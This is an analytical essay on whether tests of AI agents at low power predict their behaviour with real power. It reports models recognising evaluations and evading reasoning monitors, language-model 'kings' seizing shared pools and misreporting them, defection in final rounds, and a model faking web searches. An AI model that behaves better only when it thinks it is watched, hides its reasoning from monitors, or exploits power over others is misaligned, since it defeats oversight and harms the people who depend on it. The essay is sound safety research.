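Anthropic, OpenAI and outside evaluators have all looked for signs that language models can detect when they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* covers Anthropic's 2025 findings, which count cases where the model refused to answer or told its evaluators that it suspected a test. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of audit transcripts in which the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

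To stay close to ordinary use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past conversations with models, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had newer models redo that turn. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, instead used six environments meant to reveal deception or sabotage.

| Model | Test | Runs with signs of suspicion |
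|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's alignment tests | about 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's behavioral audit | about 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's repeated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's repeated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, extra-high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

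We can't read the whole table as one trend, because the tests and the ways of counting differ. But in both cases where two models took the same test, the newer one showed more suspicion. The rate was 0.76% in the original employee conversations, which were real and involved a mixture of models. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given how often it recognized the tests and how little time Apollo had.

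The trend has continued. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes suspicion harder to measure, because OpenAI and Apollo look for it in a model's reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

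Cannell's agents would avoid the problem because they would never hear of simulations. Language models, however, learn from human writing that includes fiction about simulated worlds and research on how to test AIs. Cannell advises against putting an agent trained on much of the internet in a simbox, since it might manipulate its way out and its awareness would spoil the test. Developers could filter everything about AI testing out of the training data, but a model that still knew about computers, video games and psychology experiments might work out the idea for itself. Even a text-adventure simbox has this difficulty, because its agents need to read. They would have to learn language inside the game or from a very restricted library.

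A brain-like AGI that learned mainly from experience might be easier to keep ignorant, at least until it had to do a job in the real world.

### Checking what the agent believed

One check is to ask another model to tell simulated runs from real ones. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of runs, one original and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run of GPT-6 Astra as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable agent may notice clues that the judge misses.

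Experimenters can also run the same scenario with an agent whose reward function has no social terms. If this agent defects freely, the temptation is believable, at least to an agent with the same knowledge and intelligence. If it behaves perfectly too, the scenario can't distinguish a kind agent from a cautious one. GPT-5.6 Sol unintentionally served this purpose in the ExploitGym experiment, because its attacks showed that a model could find the decoy worth attacking.

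The agent's other behavior can hint at whether it suspects a test. A ruler that plants orchards and repairs granaries probably expects its reign to last, while one that neglects them may suspect that the experiment will end soon. The experimenters could also tell some agents that they are in a test. If those agents defect much less than the rest, most of the others had probably not already assumed they were being tested. If both groups behave equally well, the result is ambiguous, since all of the agents may have suspected a test from the start.

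After the test, researchers can exclude the runs in which an agent said it suspected it was being tested. In OpenAI's repeated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. Among tasks where neither model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra received about 57% fewer. Openly stated suspicion therefore does not explain the improvement, although silent suspicion still could.

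Transformer reports that Anthropic researchers tried to reduce even unspoken suspicion of being tested by suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of concepts such as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of tests explains only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone and that recognizing a test reminded it of its ethical principles. That would be less sinister than deliberate faking, but an agent that needs the reminder might not get one when it has real power.

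### What no test can reach

Suppose experimenters use all these methods, every check turns out well, and an agent of roughly human ability treats its subjects kindly through decades of believing it rules its world. A deployed AGI could still be more intelligent than that agent and have options that no simulated world contains.

An AGI would also know more about its own situation. It can hardly do useful work in the real world without learning about computers, and it could then learn that developers test agents in false worlds. If it grew up in one, it might resent this or stop trusting the people who made it. Experimenters could tell a simulated agent the truth to see how it reacts, but the agent would then have good reason to suspect that it is now in another false world.

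An agent with real power can also gather evidence that no experimenter can offer. A tester can let an agent destroy every off switch inside the simulation, but must keep one outside it. An AGI that people had put in charge of every data center and power station could confirm, over months or years, that nobody was left who could shut it down. Its estimate of q might then fall lower than in any test, and an agent that had behaved well only out of caution could begin to defect.

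## What experiments have found when an agent's power is raised

Researchers have raised agents' power on purpose in much simpler worlds than Cannell's. For *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Abhilekh Borah had four copies of a language model share a pool of money and varied one copy's power between versions of the game. The pool starts at $120, and a game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, an ordinary agent takes between $0 and $30, in multiples of $3. Whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool collapses permanently. The four agents can therefore take a total of $60 a round, or $15 each, without shrinking a full pool.

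An agent's payoff for the round is

payoff = (amount it takes)/3 + (amount everyone leaves)/4

An agent that takes another $3 gains $1 from the first term and loses $0.75 from the second, for a net gain of $0.25. Each of the other three agents loses $0.75. Every round therefore gives agents a small incentive to defect.

In the equal version, all four agents choose at once. In the boss version, three workers choose first, and a boss sees what they took before taking up to $30 itself. In the king version, the king also moves last but can take everything the three peasants leave in the pool. In the final version, the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and it may lie. The boss gains information, the king gains control over resources, and the king that can lie gains some control over what others believe. We can rank these versions by how much power they give one agent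 but can't say how far apart they are.

### Eleven models under a boss and a king

Borah ran each of eleven models five times in each version. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. On average it was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport the pool. The leader's share in the table is the average fraction of the remaining money that the boss or king took.

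| Model | Survival: equals | Survival: boss | Survival: king | Survival: misreporting king | Leader's share: boss | Leader's share: king | Leader's share: misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 11.9% | 29.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 17.6% | 41.9% | 20.5% |
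| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 40.0% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 35.6% | 26.4% | 29.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 34.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 41.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 22.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.7% | 15.2% | 52.4% |

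Six models had perfect survival rates in both the version with equals and the version with bosses. A tester who predicted the same result with a king would have been right about only two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini. DeepSeek's pool lasted in three of five runs with a king, and the pools of GPT-5, Mistral and Gemma never lasted. GPT-4o and Gemini also lost their perfect records when the king could misreport the pool.

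Seeing how the models behaved as bosses would not have helped the tester much in predicting how they would behave as kings. Mistral and Gemini each took about 35% of what the workers had left when they were bosses, but as kings, Mistral took everything and Gemini took only 15%.

### One model, several trends

The drop in GPT-5's survival rate from 100% with a boss to 0% with a king may not reflect a sudden change of character, because its leader took almost exactly the same share in both versions. Borah also counted how often each agent took more than its equal part of the sustainable amount and had two people judge whether samples of the models' reasoning were prosocial or self-interested.

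| Measure for GPT-5 | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the pool lasted | 100% | 0% |
| Leader's average share of what was left | 37.3% | 37.5% |
| Rounds in which the leader took too much | 100% | 70.3% |
| Choices in which subordinates took too much | 7.8% | 63.7% |
| Leader's sampled reasoning judged prosocial | 80% | 25% |

If an experimenter plotted survival, GPT-5 would seem to get sharply worse between boss and king. The leader's share would stay flat, and the leader's rate of taking too much would even fall, as if power had improved GPT-5's behavior.

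The boss took about $30 in every round, the most the rules allowed. The three workers took about $9 each, so the group took $57 and the pool refilled. The perfect survival rate came from the cap and the workers' restraint, so it is little evidence of what the boss would have done without a cap. GPT-5's king took less in the first round, $25.80 on average, but its peasants took about $15.60 each. That brought the total to $72.60, and the pool began to shrink. One peasant reasoned that it could be sure only of what it took for itself, because the king might take the rest.

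The survival rate could drop sharply as the leader's cap rises, even if the leader's character never changed. For example, if a leader always takes as much as it can and its three subordinates take $9 each, a cap of $33 lets the group take exactly $60 a round, and the pool lasts. Raising the cap to $36 brings the total to $63, and the pool collapses in the fifth round.

People who have to live under a powerful AI may care most about whether the pool lasts, but the leader's choices are better evidence of how the AI itself will behave. It is preferable to script the subordinates to take the same amount however powerful the leader is, because unscripted subordinates react to power, and not always by taking as much as they can. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave language models high-status and low-status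 roles, such as principal and teacher. GPT-5 complied with 5.2% of unsafe requests from a low-status partner and 7.4% from a high-status one. A higher rank may therefore add to an agent's power by making others more obedient.

### Greed, planning and the last round

Survival rates also don't distinguish selfishness from poor planning. In one game, GPT-4o-mini's peasants left $78, and its king took $72. The king earned $25.50 that round, but the pool collapsed because only $6 remained. If the king had taken $18, the remaining $60 would have refilled the pool. If the peasants had kept taking the same amount, the king would have earned $21 in each of the 12 rounds, or $252 in all. A perfectly selfish king that planned ahead would have treated the peasants better, at least for a while. GPT-4o-mini could do the necessary calculation, since it scored 100% on a separate test of choosing a sustainable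 amount, but as king it planned only for the current round.

GPT-4o's perfect record under a king, by contrast, makes it look more prosocial than it was. Its king usually took between $15 and $20 a round until round 11, then about $75 in round 12. In the sampled reasoning from that last round, the king noted that it no longer needed to consider sustainability and set out to maximize its own payoff. A king who takes $75 instead of $15 earns an extra $5 and costs each peasant $15. Its earlier restraint seems to have depended on the future value of the pool, so the last round is better evidence of how it treats people when it has nothing more to gain from them.

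Counts of lies need similar care. Across the six models for which Borah reports them, kings who could misreport gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Their instructions said that the announcement did not need to match the truth, which comes close to inviting them to lie. In one game, o3's king announced $80 when the pool held $120, and then took nothing. The low figure was meant to preserve the pool by encouraging peasants to take less. For these six models, the power to misreport shortened the pool's life by an average of 0.7 rounds, which could easily be due to chance. It also raised the leader's share by about nine percentage points, so lying mainly affected how the money was divided.

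Borah checked whether the word "king" had prompted the models to act like a tyrant from literature. With neutral names such as "Agent D," GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed in every run and GPT-4o's still lasted. The small number of runs is a more serious problem, because a model whose pool really survives 55% of the time would still produce five survivals out of five about 5% of the time. Borah had also set the models to choose their most likely output each time, and in some cases the five runs show no variation at all. Gemini's five runs with a king therefore provide little more evidence than one run would. When Borah let GPT-4o vary its outputs more, its pool's survival rate with a king fell to 80%.

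### Human bosses and kings

The rules come from an experiment on people in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). The experiment put 280 students at two American universities into 70 anonymous groups of four. Each group played for money only once, so players had no later rounds to consider and nobody could retaliate against the last player.

Half the groups (36) shared a common pool like Borah's. Nine were groups of equals, eight had a boss and 19 had a king. Groups with a boss left about as much in the pool as groups of equals (p = 0.71). Groups with a king left much less (p < 0.01), partly because the peasants also held back less than equals did (p = 0.02). As with GPT-5, a tester who had tried only bosses would have had no reliable warning about kings.

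The students who played king took an average of about $48 of the roughly $70 that the peasants had left. That is far more than GPT-4o ($17.40) or GPT-5 took in the first round, though less than Llama ($60) or GPT-4o-mini ($72.60). Cox and colleagues give the students' average as $18.16, but they plot each king's choice as $30 minus the amount taken, so this figure counts only what kings took beyond $30. Borah reads it as the whole amount and concludes that GPT-4o is the closest to human behavior. Since the students had only one round, GPT-4o's last round, when it took about $75, is arguably a fairer comparison.

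In the other 34 groups, each player started with $10 of their own and could put some of it into a shared fund that tripled contributions. A king could take whatever the others had contributed. The payoffs were the same as in the common-pool game, so the king had the same power and faced the same temptation. Yet these kings took $0.63 on average, while kings in the common-pool game took $18.16 on the same scale. Peasants contributed about as much to the shared fund as they left in the common pool.

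Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. Money that people put into a fund looks like a gift, and a king may want to return the kindness. In the common pool, the king mainly sees that the peasants have already taken something. Two tests at the same power level can therefore give very different defection rates, depending on who seems to have owned the money first. After noticing the striking difference between the two games, the researchers doubled the number of groups with kings to rule out a fluke. But the final result also includes the groups in which they first noticed the difference, so the p-values make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

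Later work suggests that the damage also occurs in repeated games. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, combined better information with the ability to take what others had provided or left, and again found that unequal power was harmful. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* examines strategies that compete and evolve in two repeated games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, cooperation became less common as power became more unequal, which fits the earlier point about tit for tat.

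### Complete control over ten dollars

In a dictator game, one player has complete power over how to divide a sum of money with another. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, put eight language models in this position and collected up to 100 answers for each model and setting. Most models usually split the money equally, and when they didn't, they tended to give away more than half. People give about 28% on average.

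As king, GPT-4o-mini had the same kind of control over the remaining pool and took nearly all of it. Einwiller and colleagues tested different models, but their task was also different. Borah gives the king a payoff formula and asks how much to take, whereas a request to divide $10 with somebody makes fairness the obvious issue. A model may have learned in training that an equal split is the respectable answer. If so, fair splits in the dictator game would be weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it has a job to do and a score to maximize.

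Einwiller and colleagues varied the size of the gain but not the dictator's power. People become less generous as the sum grows, while Gemini 2.0 Flash became more generous. Extrapolating Gemini's trend to a real fortune would be rash, because the money was imaginary and Gemini was also much more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin."

### Learning agents with built-in social motives

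In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested two existing social reward specifications that encourage cooperation among equals on agents with unequal rewards and abilities. The agents were small reinforcement learners, which resemble the agents in a social-instinct design more closely than language models do.

One specification is inequity aversion. It changes agent i's reward from rᵢ to

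rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all agents other than i. Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The α term, which we might call envy, penalizes agent i for having less than others. The β term, which we might call guilt, penalizes it for having more, so it is the term that could restrain a powerful agent.

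The other specification borrows the psychological idea of social value orientation, which describes how much weight someone gives to their own outcome and to other people's. It turns the comparison into an angle:

θᵢ = arctan(average e of the others / eᵢ)

The agent then loses w × |θ* − θᵢ|, where θ* is the angle its designers want and w is the strength of the motive. Demir and colleagues set θ* to 45°, so an agent has no penalty when it earns exactly the average of what the others earn.

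The experiments used two standard games. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colors. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it collects and loses 2 points whenever the other agent takes a coin of its color. In Harvest, ten agents pick apples, which grow back only if enough apples remain nearby. The agents can also zap one another, which removes the victim for 25 time steps.

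In the unequal versions, either some agents earned 1.5 points per item and others 0.5, or some had an extra ability, such as a wider zapping beam. Agents that earned more per item sometimes had less power over others. In unequal Coins, the lower-earning agent could make its partner lose 3 points by taking the wrong coin, while the higher-earning agent could make its partner lose only 1.

#### How fairness rewarded an attack

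In Harvest, Demir and colleagues set α to 3 and β to 0.05, so envy was 60 times as strong as guilt. If all ten agents have just picked their first apple, a low-paid agent has 0.5 points and each of the five high-paid agents has 1.5. The low-paid agent's penalty at that step is 3/9 × 5 × 1, or about 1.67 points, more than three times what its apple was worth. Nobody has defected, but the formula penalizes a gap caused by unequal pay in the same way as one caused by defection.

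An agent can shrink this penalty by earning more or by making the others earn less. With inequity aversion, the low-paid agents stopped moving and left the apples to the high-paid ones. With social value orientation, the low-paid agents aimed their zaps at the high-paid ones, which narrowed the gap. Both motives had produced better results than purely selfish learning when all ten agents were equal, so a designer who tested only equal agents would have had no sign that the same reward function could reward an attack.

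The poorer agents behaved badly in these cases, so the cases don't show strong agents mistreating weak ones. They show that a social motive with the same formula can have a different effect when agents stop being equal. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would not have this particular flaw as long as designers left out the version for enemies, because an agent would gain nothing from a friend's loss.

The wider beam comes closer to a test of power over others. Selfish agents with this beam zapped more effectively than the rest. Inequity aversion made the group more peaceful overall but widened the gap between agents with wide and ordinary beams. In Coins, an extra ability could hurt the agent that had it. When that agent took its partner's coin, only coins of the agent's own color appeared for the next 25 steps. Among selfish learners, the partner collected most of these coins, and the agent with the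 ability earned less.

#### A stronger conscience for stronger agents

Demir and colleagues changed the specifications in three ways. First, they measured each agent's running total on a scale from the lowest to the highest value it had reached so far. In their example, one of two prisoners serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever happens. If both cooperate, one serves one year and the other six. On their own scales, each is two-thirds of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so the comparison no longer penalizes either of them.

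They then multiplied each agent's social motives by a factor φ, to hold agents with more influence to a higher standard. For inequity aversion in Harvest, φ was 4 for low-paid and ordinary agents, and 6 for agents with higher pay or a wider beam. Finally, the agents no longer had automatic access to everyone's rewards, and instead learned how others were doing from the agents they could see, which passed on what they knew about the rest.

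With all three changes, both agents in unequal Coins learned to collect only their own coins under inequity aversion. In Harvest, the low-paid agents no longer singled out the high-paid ones, and the gap between agents with wide and ordinary beams disappeared. These results suggest that designers can adjust a social motive to suit an unequal world. But the main comparison introduces all three changes together, so we can't tell how much the stronger motive for influential agents contributed.

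It is also hard to know which agent should get the stronger motive. Demir and colleagues chose the values of φ by hand. In Coins with inequity aversion, the agent with the extra ability had the weaker motive, with a φ of 8 compared with 13.5 for its ordinary partner. Demir and colleagues suggest that future systems could learn these weights during training. But a deployed AGI's influence might keep growing after training, and its φ would then have to increase too.

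The new scale could make guilt too weak at much higher power levels. Because every running total now lies between 0 and 1, guilt cannot exceed φβ. For a high-paid agent in Harvest, this maximum is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 points per step, a fifth of what one apple is worth to it. The original guilt term grew with the agent's advantage without limit. If a deployed agent could gain a thousand times as much as any agent in Harvest, the repaired version would not raise this maximum. Good results in the tested range might therefore not reveal that the motive is much too weak for the target range.

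### Levels these experiments did not reach

Each experiment with AI agents compares only a few settings of power. Borah tests four, which differ in kind as well as in amount, and Demir and colleagues mostly compare two types of agent at a time. Neither study raises a single power ratio through, say, 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 while keeping everything else the same, and neither includes true dependents.

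The reigns are also too short to show slow changes in a ruler. Borah's kings know that the game will end after 12 rounds, and an episode of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps. Borah's kings also have no advantage in intelligence over the peasants, since the same model plays both. Borah could read and follow every step of their reasoning, which might not be possible with an agent more capable than the people overseeing it.

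Some of these gaps would be easy to close. An experimenter could raise the leader's cap in Borah's game from $30 to $90 in steps of $3, which gives 21 power levels. Scripted subordinates would always take $9 each, so their fear of the leader could not affect the result. The experimenter could hide the number of rounds in some games and announce the last round in others, then compare what the leader takes at each cap. Running a few hundred varied games per level, instead of five nearly identical ones, might give results good enough to fit a trend.

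## Measuring defection rates and fitting a trend

Before fitting a trend, experimenters need to know how precisely each count measures an agent's real defection rate. A count of zero is the easiest to misread. Suppose an agent never defects in 1,000 episodes at one power level. Its real rate could be zero, or it could be so low that 1,000 episodes happened to miss it. If the real rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of a clean record in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

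(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

After five episodes with no defections, the 95% upper confidence limit on the defection rate is about 45%. After 1,000 such episodes, it is about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million episodes with no defections.

Even a defection rate of 0.3% is risky if a deployed system has many chances to defect. An agent with that rate has a 95% probability of defecting at least once in 1,000 chances. If developers want to keep the total risk over 10,000 chances below 1%, they need to show that the rate is no more than about one in a million, which takes the 3 million clean episodes. With small agents and one-minute episodes, a thousand computers could finish these in 50 hours. But 3 million simulated thirty-year reigns, run at ten times real-time speed, would take 9 million computer-years.

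These limits also hold only if the episodes are independent samples of the situations that matter. A thousand episodes that differ only in the color of the huts provide little more evidence than one. And if developers plan to train a new agent for the real world, they need to know how often the design produces an agent that defects. If they have trained five agents and none defected, the upper limit on the share of agents that defect is 45%, even if each agent played a million episodes.

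### What engineers learned from ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate could conclude from a period without failures. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

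t₀/(t₀ + t)

It therefore has only a 50% chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, an agent that has gone 1,000 episodes without defecting has a 50% chance of going another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of going another million.

An observer who already has good reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons, not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that should typically run for a million hours before failing, and testers who are prepared to run it for a thousand. To accept the system after a clean test, the testers essentially have to believe before they start that it meets the million-hour requirement.

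A training method's good record is limited evidence that the next agent it produces will behave well. If all n earlier agents behaved well, and the observer knows nothing else, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten well-behaved agents, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%, and this estimate applies only if the next agent is similar enough to the first ten.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

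Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether a trend could replace the missing tests. In data from one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after programmers removed one bug and 0.00077 after they removed six. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line fits the six points fairly well, with a correlation of −0.91. If we extend the line, it reaches the required rate of about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs at the 24th bug. Even if the line were exactly right, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

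The line is also less trustworthy than the correlation suggests. Most of the improvement came from the early repairs, and at the sixth bug the line is already too low by a factor of three. A line fitted to only the last four points reaches the required rate around the 68th bug instead of the 24th.

Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy. For a test of power, an obvious doubt is whether the agent recognized the test. Suppose an experimenter has 3 million clean episodes but thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent saw through all of them and would defect half the time outside the test. The expected defection rate is then at least 0.5%,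 or 5,000 times the one-in-a-million limit. Running another 3 million episodes of the same kind would barely change that estimate.

### Three trends through the same counts

When some episodes end in defection, an experimenter can fit a trend to the defection rates. Suppose the experimenter runs 1,000 independent episodes at each of five power levels, r = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and counts 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 defections. The defection rate roughly doubles each time power doubles.

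The simplest rule, rate = 0.002r, fits these counts very well, but at r = 1,000 it predicts a defection rate of 200%. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, warn engineers that a formula with no theory behind it may fit the available data excellently and still give nonsense when extrapolated.

One way to keep the rate below 100% is to assume that the odds of defection, i.e., the number of defections for each episode without one, are proportional to power:

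odds = 0.002r, so rate = 0.002r/(1 + 0.002r)

Another is to use a curve that levels off:

rate = 0.2r/(100 + r)

This rate can never exceed 20%. An agent might behave this way if only a fifth of the situations it meets could tempt it to defect. The table compares the invented counts with the defections each curve predicts in 1,000 episodes.

| Power level r | Invented count | Odds curve | Leveling-off curve |
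|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| 16 | 31 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| 64 | not tested | 113.5 | 78.0 |
| 1,000 | not tested | 666.7 | 181.8 |

The leveling-off curve misses the count at r = 16 by 3.4, but chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about 5. The data therefore give no good reason to reject either curve. At r = 1,000, the odds curve predicts a defection rate of about 67%, while the leveling-off curve predicts about 18%.

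Some algebra shows why the tests can't settle the matter. If we multiply the top and bottom of the odds curve by 500, it becomes r/(500 + r). Both curves then have the form

rate = c × r/(h + r)

Here c is the limit the defection rate approaches as power grows, and h is the power level at which the rate is half of c. The odds curve has c = 100% and h = 500, and the leveling-off curve has c = 20% and h = 100. As long as r is much smaller than h, the rate is close to (c/h) × r, and c/h is 0.002 for both curves. The experimenter has measured this ratio fairly well but has learned very little about c, which matters most at r = 1,000.

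Even a ceiling of 5% is hard to rule out. The curve 0.05r/(18 + r) predicts 23.5 defections at r = 16 instead of the observed 31, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. At r = 1,000, this curve predicts a rate of 4.9%.

A confidence interval is usually calculated on the assumption that the curve has the right shape, so it doesn't solve the problem. For the odds curve, the 95% interval at r = 1,000 runs from about 61% to 72%. This range reflects chance variation in the five counts but not the possibility that the odds stop growing in proportion to power.

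Another rule follows the odds curve up to r = 100 and predicts 100% defection above it. It makes the same predictions as the odds curve at the five tested levels, so running more episodes at those levels could not distinguish the two. An agent could have a reason to switch this abruptly, such as finding that nobody can stop it anymore. A rule that drops to 0% above r = 100 fits equally well, so the data alone do not show that the danger grows, either.

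These difficulties would remain even if the agent never defected in any of the 5,000 episodes. The 95% upper limit on the defection rate at r = 1,000 would be about 8.8% if we still assume that the odds of defection are proportional to power, and 100% if we allow a jump beyond the tested power levels.

To choose between the odds curve and the leveling-off curve, the experimenter would do better to test higher levels than to repeat the old ones. At r = 16, the two predictions are so close that the experimenter would need about 19,000 episodes for an 80% chance of telling them apart at the 5% significance level. At r = 64, 500 to 600 episodes would be enough.

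### Hiding the highest levels

Experimenters can check a forecasting method by hiding the results at the highest power levels. They fit a curve to the lower levels, write down its predictions, and only then look at the hidden results. In the invented data set, they might fit the odds curve to r = 1, 2 and 4. The 14 defections at these levels again give odds of about 0.002r, so they would correctly forecast about 16 defections at r = 8 and 31 at r = 16.

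But this success is weak evidence for the odds curve. Because the fit rests on only 14 defections, the 95% interval for its forecast at r = 16 runs from about 17 to 51. The leveling-off curve's forecast of 28 defections and even the 5% ceiling's forecast of 24 lie well inside this interval. A better check would run enough episodes at the lower levels to narrow each curve's prediction, so that at least one of the curves could fail.

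Forecasts also become less reliable the further they reach beyond the tested levels. In this example the highest hidden level is four times the highest level used in the fit, so a correct forecast gives some support for another fourfold step, from r = 16 to r = 64. After that step, the experimenters should test again and refit the curve. Getting from r = 16 to r = 1,000 takes about three such steps, and an error in an early step would carry over into the later ones. The rule that jumps above r = 100 would pass every check below that level. Even one step can go wrong, as it did for the four models in Borah's game that had perfect records with equals and bosses but not with kings.

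Experimenters could gain more confidence by repeating the exercise with many designs. If forecasts from r = 4 to r = 16 succeeded for all of 50 designs, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give a 98% chance of success for a similar 51st design. This would be useful evidence about fourfold steps in that range, but none of the forecasts would have been about unchecked power.

OpenAI has tested its forecasts against real deployments. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied the method behind OpenAI's repeated coding tasks to ChatGPT conversations and counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in a newer model's replies. They then counted the same kinds in real conversations with that model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the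 real rates.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It had an advantage mainly where behavior changed, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

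Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is a concern for forecasting an AGI's behavior from a small simulated village, which differs from the real world far more than OpenAI's simulation differed from ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

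### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A large deployment can expose failures that are too rare to appear in a test of any practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts such failures from near misses. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an "elicitation probability," the probability that an answer shows a particular behavior, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. A query that produces these instructions once in 10,000 answers will probably look harmless in a single trial, but it is much more likely to cause a failure than one that produces them once in a billion.

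Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Their method assumes that the highest scores behave like the upper end of a Gumbel distribution, one of three types of distribution that describe extreme values under fairly general conditions. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line:

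ln(share of queries above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extends the line to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger deployment.

As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. Then −ln p drops by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the straight line continues to hold, −ln p drops by a further quarter of its current value with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 0.0056, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.02.

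Experimenters could apply this to prosocial behavior by treating each situation in the simulated world as a query. They would estimate the agent's probability of defecting in each situation by running it many times, or read it from the agent's action probabilities if it has them. From 1,000 simulated famines, they could estimate how likely the agent is to defect in the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Some of the other forecasts were far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with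 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. This improvement is important for safety decisions because a forecast that is too low may lead developers to release a dangerous system.

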